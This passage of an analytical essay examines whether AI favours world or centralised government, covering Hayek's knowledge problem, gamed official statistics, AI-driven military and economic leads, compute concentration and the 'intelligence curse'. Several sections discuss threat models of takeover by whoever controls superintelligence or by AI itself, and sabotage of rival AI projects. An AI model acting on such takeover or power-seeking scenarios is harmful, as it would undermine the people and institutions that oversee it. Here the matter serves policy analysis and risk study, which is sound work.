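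In the model, central ownership is better whenever λ is above the threshold. It might still be better when λ is below the threshold, for instance if headquarters' own effort is especially valuable, so the table doesn't show that local control wins there.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support the model with the history of American retail. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each one stocked. The four largest retailers' share of American sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. These facts fit the model, but they predate transformative AI, and chains also grew for other reasons, such as cheaper transport.

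### From a café chain to a planet

The model is about companies, so applying it to states is an extrapolation. A company mostly wants profit, while a government has to choose among many aims. A café chain that misjudges its customers loses them to a rival, but a world government would have no rivals. Walmart also relies on prices from outside markets to judge what a lorry or a building is worth. Hayek's teacher Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a state that owned all the factories and machines would have no such prices.

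The model also uses the same λ regardless of how many cafés headquarters combines or which ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that this is a strong assumption, and it is even stronger for a planet. Coordination between Peru and Norway could be extremely valuable in a pandemic but almost worthless for planning bus routes. If so, even unlimited processing capacity would justify centralising only some powers, as federalists want.

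How much a world government needs to know depends on what it does. An authority that inspected large AI training runs would have to know where the chips were and how much electricity they used, but not what individual people wanted. Hayek's argument therefore has little force against such an authority, but much more against one that tried to run the world's schools or economy.

Two papers from June 2026 seem to reach opposite results about running a whole economy. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* proves that a general version of the planning problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can correctly determine for every possible economy and policy goal whether some allocation of resources would achieve the goal. But markets can't solve undecidable problems either. A government also has only one economy to run, and it can accept a good plan without proof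 that the plan is the best.

Ricardo Alonzo Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, simulates economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. In five test worlds, a central planner had an average welfare loss of 0.11, compared with 0.31 for a market and 0.27 for an improved market. He warns against reading much into these results. The planner could use the full table of which industries supply which others, while the firms could not. In a typical world, about 41 percent of sectors had no firm at all. He also assumed that the planner never violated people's rights. The simulation is a useful start on a fair test, but it isn't evidence that planning would work.

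### When local people get the AI too

Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that knowledge can also move from the center to local operators. In many franchises, the manual already covers the local decisions, while headquarters staff have the hard-to-explain skills in marketing and supply chains. AI could give a single restaurant owner those skills. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it, and he expects AI to spread at least as quickly as the internet did. He also doubts that a model of the firm can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

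In the model, Goldfarb's argument amounts to a higher α. If headquarters can process all 200 cafés and α rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold for λ rises from 1.2 to 1.8. But α cannot exceed 1, so the threshold never rises much above 2. Empowering local people would therefore protect local control where coordination brings modest gains, but not where it more than doubles the value of everyone's effort.

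Evidence from earlier technologies is also mixed. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) contrasts ambassadors with nurses. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace because they could not consult their governments in time, but they lost most of that power when communication became faster. Nurses have gained responsibility because computers let them diagnose complaints that used to need a doctor.

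Bloom and colleagues compare the cost of knowing an answer with the cost of asking for it. Suppose a district health office sees 100 cases of a rare disease each year. Training staff to handle them would cost $50,000 a year, while referring them to the capital costs $400 each, or $40,000 in total, so the office refers them. If an AI adviser cut the training cost to $5,000, the office would handle the cases itself. If AI also cut the cost of a referral to $4, the office would go back to referring them, for $400 a year.

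Their data come from manufacturers in the United States and Europe. Plant managers had more freedom over investment, hiring and new products where firms used software that combined all their records, and less where an internal network made it easier to consult headquarters. The two effects were about the same size. Design software similarly gave production workers more say, though the effect of networks on workers was too weak to be sure of. Because firms choose their own technology, the researchers also used differences in telephone costs between countries and distance from the German town where the leading business software began, and the results became stronger.

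AI makes it easier both to learn things and to ask others, so we can't tell from these findings whether it will centralize or decentralize decisions. But the findings are evidence against the assumption that better technology always centralizes decisions.

AI could also let a government use local knowledge without giving up control to local people. For Hayek, leaving a decision to the person on the spot meant giving that person some power. Emperors had to rely on landlords like Apion, who had interests of their own. A world government could put the same AI system in every village, where it would learn the local circumstances but follow orders from the capital. Decisions would be local in Hayek's sense, but local people would have no more power over them than before. This would work only if the system reliably followed its instructions.

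### False reports and gamed measures

More data doesn't help a ruler if people have reason to falsify it. Officials who fear punishment for failure tend to report success. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to announce record harvests, and the government at first claimed 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, when the true figure was about 200 million. The state took grain based on the inflated reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

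The problem is worse in autocracies, where journalists and opposition parties cannot safely correct the official figures. Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared countries' reported growth with the brightness of their lights at night. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent. Ronald Wintrobe, an economist who studies dictatorship, called the underlying problem the dictator's dilemma: the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler knows about what they think.

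Automated monitoring can get around some dishonest officials. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone et al., 2022) found that when China automated its air-quality stations, reported levels of one major pollutant immediately rose by 35 percent, which suggests that officials had been hiding a great deal of pollution. Satellites and AI audits could check what officials report about harvests, building works and data centres in the same way.

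But people also learn to distort what machines measure. In the Chinese city of Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton into air monitors to make the air look cleaner, and a court convicted them in 2017. Even a measure that nobody falsifies can cause harm once money depends on it. Scott describes a French tax on doors and windows, which assessors could count without entering a house. Peasants then built homes with fewer openings, which harmed their health.

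A government could punish regions that exaggerate their needs. In Fernández Salguero's simulation, penalties made exaggeration unprofitable, but he tested only one kind, and the result doesn't cover regions that coordinate their lies. Regions could also use AI to make false reports more convincing. Inspectors may be dishonest too, and a world state would have no foreign government to expose them.

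Repression can also make the data AI learns from worse. The political scientist Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, trained an AI system to recognise posts that Chinese censors would remove. It performed worse where there had been more repression, because people who censor themselves leave little for it to learn from. Adding material from the uncensored world helped. A repressive world government would have no such material to add, though it might watch people in other ways, such as by recording private conversations.

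### Conflict and delay

Perfect knowledge of what people want doesn't settle what to do when they want different things. Suppose a world government can spend a sum on sea walls, hospitals or cash payments, and three equal groups rank them as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sea walls | Hospitals | Cash |
| B | Hospitals | Cash | Sea walls |
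| C | Cash | Sea walls | Hospitals |

If two groups out of three prefer sea walls to hospitals, two prefer hospitals to cash, and two prefer cash to sea walls, every option loses a vote against one of the others. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the outcome. An AI system could suggest dividing the money, but the groups would then disagree about how to divide it.

A government that knows what people need may still not want to provide it. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, which killed about five million people, happened because Stalin used the information he had to take as much grain as possible, not because he miscalculated. Better information might have helped a government like his find even more grain.

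Acemoglu adds that Hayek cared about creating knowledge as well as using it. Shopkeepers often discover what customers want by offering something new, and a central system cannot collect results from experiments nobody has run. A central government could run its own experiments, but it would have to let some local offices do things it expected to fail.

Distance imposes a stricter limit, though it hardly matters on Earth. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) points out that Hayek's planner has to react in time as well as collect information. A signal can travel halfway round the world through optical fibre in about a tenth of a second, which is too slow for some financial trading and some weapons but much faster than any parliament can act. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a settlement there would wait 6 to 44 minutes for an answer from Earth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig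 treat similar figures as round-trip times, but they are for one direction. Nearly every urgent decision would have to be made on Mars, however capable the computers on Earth were. The nearest star other than the Sun is over four light years away, so a government on Earth couldn't supervise a settlement there in any ordinary sense.

### One government with many local policies

Supporters of a larger state can reply that AI would let it stop treating everyone alike. An AI system could ask every resident of a district what they wanted and adjust school hours or health services to suit them. This would lower heterogeneity costs. Even an official language would matter much less if every office could deal with citizens in the language they spoke at home.

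This might favour much larger states than today's without making a single world state the best choice. In the earlier example of the line model, the efficient number of countries was 100. If the cost of distance from government fell by 99 percent, the efficient number would still be ten.

Some policies, such as traffic rules, cannot vary from one resident to the next. People who think a practice is deeply wrong will not accept it in a neighboring province just because the residents there voted for it. Voters also press for equal treatment, as Oates points out.

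Tailoring also gives the centre wide discretion. A government that set separate taxes and services for every district could quietly reward its supporters, and residents would find it hard to tell favouritism from a sensible response to local needs. It could also change people to suit its policies. Jacob Levy notes in Cato Unbound that Scott's planners often succeed in reshaping society until they know enough for their own purposes, rather than simply failing for lack of information.

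Provinces would lose bargaining power too. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018), in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, give the example of a wholesaler who depends on a retailer's knowledge of local customers. With the paper's figures scaled up to round numbers, the two gain 300 together and split it equally. If software gives the wholesaler the same knowledge, the total rises to 400 because nobody holds back effort, but the wholesaler keeps all of it and the retailer's gain falls from 150 to nothing.

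A provincial government also has influence if the centre needs its knowledge to govern. Once the centre can get that knowledge elsewhere, the province's residents may receive better services while their representatives lose much of their influence. This is a reason for a federation to protect provincial powers by law. The centre could also give provinces its AI tools and let them tailor services to local conditions, which would provide many of the same benefits without moving decisions to the centre.

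### Governments that use AI at scale

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven emirates with about 11 million people. Its government wants AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to transform half of government sectors, services and processes within two years. Hamza Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, reports that the cabinet has approved a strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, on which ministries can build and run agents. Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud are among the first 17 partners. Huda Ata (2026), in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, describes a plan to train more than 80,000 government employees.

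The UAE's programme for using AI agents in government goes beyond paperwork. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that over 100 federal officials attended a workshop in August on using agents for strategy, forecasting and policy, under the slogan "Human leads, AI enables". Dubai, one of the seven emirates, has its own programme, which will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government bodies, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026).

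So far these are only plans, not evidence that the government knows its people better or decides more wisely. The country has about 0.14 percent of the world's population, so even complete success would be weak evidence about governing a planet. The plans could still be a useful test of who gains power from AI. A shared platform makes it easier for the centre to see what every ministry is doing, while the agents built on it make each ministry more capable. Dubai's separate programme shows that members of a federation can adopt AI independently.

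### What would settle the question

The best evidence would come from governments that introduce the same AI tools in some offices before others. Researchers could record how much each office may spend, or how many people it may hire, without approval from above, much as Bloom and colleagues did for factories. If this discretion fell soon after each office received the tools, that would support Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, while a rise would support Goldfarb. Researchers would have to check that politicians hadn't ordered the change for other reasons.

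A second test would have a central AI system and experienced local officials each predict a policy's effects in particular districts, including unusual ones, before anyone knew the results. The officials should have AI too, since the test is meant to compare central with local control, not AI with people. If the central system predicted the effects as well as the officials did, even in places that had changed recently, Hayek's argument would be much weaker.

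The test should also give people a reason to mislead the centre. Surprise inspections could show whether AI narrows the gap between what districts report and what is true, and whether the gap returns after a few years as officials learn what the system checks for. This matters most for a world government that controls dangerous technology, because the people it most needs to know about have the strongest reasons to hide.

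Tailoring could be tested with a different comparison, between two similar groups of towns with the same budget and the same AI. A central system would adjust services for each town in the first group, while towns in the second would make their own choices. If residents of the first group were as satisfied as those of the second, and policies varied as much from town to town, that would be good evidence that large states can serve populations with different preferences. If residents of the second group were happier even with similar services, that would show they value deciding for themselves, which better information at the centre could not give them.

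## Whether AI gives one government overwhelming force

Even if a central government knew everything its provinces knew, it would still need the force to overrule them. Forethought's scenario of an AI project that becomes a world government by default depends on a decisive strategic advantage, and so does any world government that forms by conquest. Small states need some way to survive beside countries that have far more AI.

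### From research to weapons

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) describes how a lead in AI could become a lead in nearly everything else. The process starts with AI that does research. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year, and the AI company Anthropic informally estimates that improvements after the main training run add another factor of three. Together, these multiply to a factor of about 40 a year, while the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent.

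Such rapid growth makes little difference while AI does a tiny share of the research. Suppose people do 100 units of research a year and AI does 1, and each year human research grows by 4 percent while AI research grows tenfold. The total rises from 101 to 114 after one year, 208 after two and 1,112 after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Weapons are in between, since engineers can simulate a missile but still have to test it.

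They also expect industry to grow explosively. If AI can direct robots that build factories and more robots, a country's output no longer depends on how many workers it has, and its government can use some of those factories to make weapons.

At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. Armed forces had no atomic bombs, ballistic missiles or jet fighters in service in 1940, but they had used all three by 1945. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore worry about a takeover by whichever people control superintelligence, as well as by AI itself. They also warn of a race to grab resources in space, where being slightly early could bring a very large reward.

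### How a small lead grows

Imagine that one country produces a quarter of the world's output. AI lets it double its economy every year, while the rest of the world grows by 10 percent a year until it learns to grow equally fast. From then on the leader's share stays constant, so the outcome depends on how long the others take to catch up with its growth rate:

| Time until the rest of the world grows as fast | Leader's share of world output |
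|---|---|
| 3 months | 28 percent |
| 1 year | 38 percent |
| 2 years | 52 percent |
| 5 years | 87 percent |

A three-month delay hardly matters here. But if the leader's economy doubled every month, its share would reach 72 percent in three months.

The same thing happens when two countries follow the same path but one is behind. If the lag is L and the economy doubles in time D, the leader's economy is 2^(L/D) times as large as the other's. With a lag of six months, the leader is only 1.5 percent larger if growth is 3 percent a year, but 1.4 times as large if the economy doubles every year and 64 times as large if it doubles every month. The same lag can therefore become much more dangerous as growth speeds up.

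### How far behind the followers are

The best public evidence on lags comes from open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas a closed model stays on its developer's servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compares an open model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

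The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which matters more for the use of force. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open model in October scored about as well as the best closed ones had in the spring. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests in the summer and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Its later tests, reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), showed that the gap had broadly held.

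These estimates could be too low. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives real figures for the formula. It finds that the length of the tasks closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months, and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can, which is a useful advantage but far too small to disarm a great power.

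These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. If the leading company used a model internally for six months before selling it, a public lag of three months would actually be nine. Followers have unreleased models too, so the gap that matters is between each side's best private models, which outsiders can't measure. A company that used its best model to speed up its own research could pull far ahead before anything unusual appeared in the public figures.

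### Who has the computing power

A country that downloads a model still needs chips to run it, and chips are much more concentrated than knowledge. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share of new computing power was 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

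Most American allies have very little computing power for AI. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less than one site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major known site at all. This is a problem for any plan in which small states defend themselves with AI. AISI points out that a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a small country could keep using one in a dispute with the country that made it. But if the small country rents chips from abroad, the supplier can still cut off its access to them.

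Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that computing power is America's real advantage over China. Parrack estimates the ratio at nine to one, and Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026), puts it at about seven to one. As AI improves, more computing power means more AI researchers running more experiments, and more AI workers in the economy or the army. Even if China had an identical model, by Parrack's estimate it could run only about a ninth as many copies.

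Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while America's stay divided. If five rival companies shared the American total equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. Epoch estimates that five companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. The US government could therefore control most of it by taking over a few firms, though it would first have to decide to do so.

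### Chokepoints in the chip supply

Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, where workers assemble the finished processors. A war there would hurt everyone, but Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. Epoch also expects China's largest chip designer, Huawei, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. Smuggling makes up some of the difference. Epoch's middle estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's total computing power by the end of 2025.

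A country that can't get new chips quickly loses its share of total computing capacity, because the total is growing so fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total kept growing at that rate, a small country that got no new chips would have about 40 percent of its original share after one year and 16 percent after two.

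A chip cutoff could hurt the leader too, which gives its foreign suppliers some power over it. But they could only stop its stock of chips from growing, because the chips it already had would keep working. If Taiwan's plants stopped supplying everyone, each country's share of the world's chips would be frozen, with the United States far ahead. A leader whose robots could build a complete chip industry at home would no longer need foreign suppliers, so the suppliers would have to use their power before then.

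### Threats against the leading project

Rivals could also threaten to attack a state's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, probably with cyberattacks at first, then by bombing data centres if those failed. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that because every state knows this, none can expect to win a race to superintelligence.

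Data centres are large and hard to hide, so a rival's threat to attack them is physically plausible. Knowing when to attack is much harder. Satellites may not detect a discovery that makes the same chips ten times as useful, and no single moment of economic growth would obviously justify a war. The rival has to act while the evidence is still ambiguous, because a project that is clearly about to win may already be able to defend itself.

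Faster progress would also leave less time to make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. AI advisers might help, but human decision-makers can't think ten times faster.

Nuclear weapons are a more familiar deterrent. To disarm a rival with 300 warheads, the leader would have to find and destroy nearly all of them before the rival launched one. If it had a 99 percent chance of destroying each warhead, independently of the others, it would have only a 5 percent chance of destroying them all. To have even odds, it would need a 99.77 percent chance per warhead. But the chances might not be independent. A cyberattack that disabled the rival's command system could stop every launch at once, so secure communications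 may matter more than extra warheads.

A big lead in weapons may not be enough for one government to overpower the others. For four years after 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it didn't conquer the Soviet Union or stop it from building its own. But the early American arsenal was small, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response to an attack. A government that could disarm its rivals without bloodshed, as Forethought imagines, would face far less resistance at home and abroad.

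Nuclear deterrence also protects only states that have nuclear weapons or allies willing to use them on their behalf. It protects those states from conquest but not from falling behind other states. A nuclear power could remain safe from invasion while its share of the world economy shrank to almost nothing, because threatening nuclear war over another country's growth rate isn't very credible.

### Cheap autonomous weapons

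The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that cheap weapons can help a weaker country. Ukraine had almost no navy, but it used sea drones and missiles to drive most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from its main base in Crimea. On land, small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment Ukraine damaged or destroyed, according to an early 2025 estimate by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Human pilots controlled most of these drones. Autonomous drones would need fewer trained people, which should help small countries most.

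But Ukraine is a large country with powerful friends, and it uses drones in enormous numbers. Numbers matter a great deal in a battle between machines. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester showed during the First World War that when every unit can aim at any enemy unit, a force's strength grows with the square of its size. If 3,000 drones fight 1,000 equally good ones to the end, about 2,828 of the larger force survive. The smaller side could force a draw only if each of its drones were nine times as effective. An industrial explosion would therefore favour whoever had the most factories.

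A small state doesn't have to win such a battle if it can make the invader lose more than it gains. In the past, that often meant killing enough soldiers to turn the invader's public against the war. If the invader sends only machines, the defender can destroy only equipment, which an automated economy can replace cheaply. So autonomous weapons probably help small states against today's armies more than they would against a great power with transformative AI.

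Cyberattacks are cheap too. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which an open-weight model broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that users had not yet received. A small state or a criminal gang could afford that. This gives them a way to harm a much stronger power, which may deter it from attacking, but stealing files from browsers would not stop its army if it attacked anyway.

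### Fast concentration or diffusion

People who expect fast concentration can accept that today's lags are short. Followers keep up partly because the leaders compete for customers and sell their best models, which lets everyone study what those models do. A government controlling the leading project could stop selling them. It would then have better AI researchers than its rivals and about nine times as many, and each improvement would speed up the next. Its rivals would fall more months behind, and each month would mean a larger gap in capability. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to prevent this by spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democracies beforehand, and by keeping the best AI available to many parties.

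Those who expect diffusion can reply that copying is usually easier than inventing. A rival learns a lot from knowing that something works, and it can hire the leader's staff or steal the weights, which fit on a few hard drives. Factories, power stations and weapons tests also take time, even when a very capable AI plans them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United States among the best places to build data centres, largely because projects there move quickly, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth place, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

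The lag has been fairly stable so far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December, based on a different index, is three. This is good evidence that nobody has pulled far ahead with publicly released models. It doesn't rule out a lead in unreleased models, and it comes from a period when people still did much of the work in AI research.

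For now, the stronger arguments are that AI models will spread between states and that control of chips will stay concentrated. What happens next depends mostly on the ratio L/D, where L is the followers' lag and D is the time capabilities or output take to double. If D shrank from a year to a few months while L stayed the same, the danger would rise sharply, even though the lag looked harmless. If L shrank as fast as D, the leader would gain nothing from the faster doubling.

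Companies could reveal the hidden part of L by telling a regulator when they first used each model internally and how well it performed. For industry, the measure is how long a set of robots and factories takes to produce a second set without imported parts. If that time fell from years to months in one country, foreign suppliers would lose their leverage over it. Military tests could show whether AI can find submarines and mobile missile launchers reliably enough to threaten another state's nuclear forces. Governments will probably keep those results secret, though, and a rival that can't see them may assume its own forces are vulnerable.

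## Whether leaving still restrains a government that no longer needs its people

A government whose AI systems ran its factories, offices and army might not mind if its people left. Revenue from AI could make up for the loss of residents, much as public money made up for the loss of customers in Hirschman's example of the Nigerian railways. That would weaken the case for small jurisdictions.

### What a resident is worth

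Leaving puts pressure on a government only if the government loses something when people go. A resident's yearly value to it is

V = T + S − C.

T is the tax the resident pays. S is what the resident's work and military service are worth to the state beyond that tax. C is the government spending on the resident that would stop if the resident left, so it includes schooling, health care and cash payments, but hardly any of the defence budget.

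If V is positive, the government has a reason to offer the person up to V a year to stay. If V is negative, the government saves money when the person leaves, so threatening to leave gives the person no bargaining power.

The example below uses the average tax rates of the European Union's members, as calculated by Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*: 37 percent on labour income, 19.6 percent on capital income, and 19.6 percent added to the price of what people buy. All the other figures are invented. The example assumes that both people spend everything they have left after income tax and that AI has made public services a third cheaper.

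| | Worker before automation | Recipient of public income after it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $50,000 in wages | $20,000 from the government |
| Tax on income | +$18,500 | 0 |
| Tax on spending | +$5,200 | +$3,300 |
| Work and military service | +$2,000 | 0 |
| Public services | −$15,000 | −$10,000 |
| Cash payments | 0 | −$20,000 |
| Value to the government (V) | +$10,700 | −$26,700 |

Partial automation wouldn't necessarily make V negative. In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. Output grows by 12 percent and wages rise a little, so a typical worker pays slightly more tax. The government's budget still worsens by nearly 1 percent of output if public services keep up with demand, because income shifts from labour to capital, which governments tax less. But V turns negative for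 people who can no longer earn a living, and transformative AI could put most people in that position.

Growth might make this easy to afford. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI can enlarge the tax base and pay for more public goods without higher tax rates. A government that collected $200,000 per resident from automated industry could spare $26,700. But being able to afford the spending doesn't give the government a reason to worry about losing residents.

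### Somewhere to go

A person who wants to leave also needs another government to let them in, and that government can make the same calculation. Each year, the worker in the example would be worth about $10,700 to any similar country, while the recipient would cost it $26,700 if it paid the same public income.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in a footnote to *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays about how AI could change the way states treat people, that the main reason to allow immigration is its economic benefit, which exists only while people do useful work. Countries also admit refugees and relatives for other reasons, but they usually limit the numbers. Automation could therefore remove a government's reason to keep people at the same time as it removes its neighbours' main reason to accept them. Under a world government, people would have no other country to move to.

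### Why states came to serve their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their people partly because they depended on them. Governments needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, and both countries later became democracies. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than voting, the visible way citizens control a state, and that people overlook it because every state has had it.

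Dependence also limits the use of force. A government can't badly mistreat the families its soldiers and police come from, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove both limits. Each state would replace people with AI to avoid falling behind its rivals. This could all happen without a coup or an AI system that disobeys its owners. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

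Drago and Laine argue that governments and large companies look after ordinary people either because it pays or because people can threaten their hold on power. If AI removes the first reason, a state has no financial motive to fund schools, even if parents would still prefer human teachers. A state that taxed AI heavily to give everyone an income might also lose ground to states that spent the money on more AI. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that many economists think afflicts countries rich in oil or minerals.

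They find a precedent in ancient weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and power spread. Turchin and colleagues also link iron and cavalry to larger states, so a technology can make states bigger while giving their people more power. AI could instead leave a state small while letting its government ignore its residents.

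### States that live on oil

A rentier state gets most of its income from resources such as oil, so it doesn't have to tax its citizens much. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who thought oil money let governments bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers shortened this to "no representation without taxation".

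The evidence that oil harms democracy is mixed. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over time and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not undermine democracy. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* that this may have been true before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. Foreign companies took much of the profit until governments seized control of it in the 1970s. Ranjit Lall filled in missing data and reached the same conclusion as Andersen and Ross. *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, which combines the results of many studies, finds a real negative link that varies greatly between regions.

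Smith and Waldner are more sceptical, and think the political curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They note that Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while producing a lot of oil. But if Andersen and Ross are right that oil began to do harm when the money started going to governments, the timing fits the argument about dependence well. The equivalent question for AI is whether its profits go to the state, to companies or to citizens.

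Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (listed as *Position*, 2026) wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

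Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear. Oman's rulers had faced an organised mass movement that wanted to overthrow them, and used welfare to win over its potential supporters. Across oil-rich countries, those facing such a threat had secondary school enrolment about 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than those without one. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own state. A government can therefore serve people whose taxes it doesn't need if it fears them. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would still help people after automation, since AI could detect nearly every plot and drones could defeat an uprising.

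Norway is the most encouraging exception. It had a stable democracy and an honest, capable bureaucracy before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* describes voters who resent having so much money locked away, which suggests they regard it as theirs. Guyana, a much newer producer, may be another exception. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

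Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Company taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. If the breakdown comes to resemble an oil state's, they write, the intelligence curse is taking hold. But by their own figures, Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. The two countries have very different governments despite these similar shares, so the revenue breakdown is a poor warning sign unless one also looks at institutions.

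Oil states are probably a better guide to the early stages of automation than to its final stage, because they still need people. Norway taxes its workers, and the Gulf monarchies employ millions of foreigners.

### Who gets permission to leave

East Germany made a calculation much like the one above for each person who applied to leave. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and well educated, and the government then built the Berlin Wall. After that it let out about 25,000 people a year. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (Michel, Miller and Peters, 2023) examines 540 randomly chosen application files from East Berlin in the 1980s. Pensioners were more likely than others to get permission, and professionals less likely. Officials refused doctors and nurses on the grounds that patients needed them.

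Active opponents of the regime were also more likely to get out, though the regime often punished them for applying to leave. Erich Mielke, the head of the secret police, complained that political prisoners were eating the state's food. "I have to think economically for our country!" he told his colleagues. West Germany sometimes paid for people's release, and it automatically gave every East German entry and citizenship, so those who got out always had a country that would admit them.

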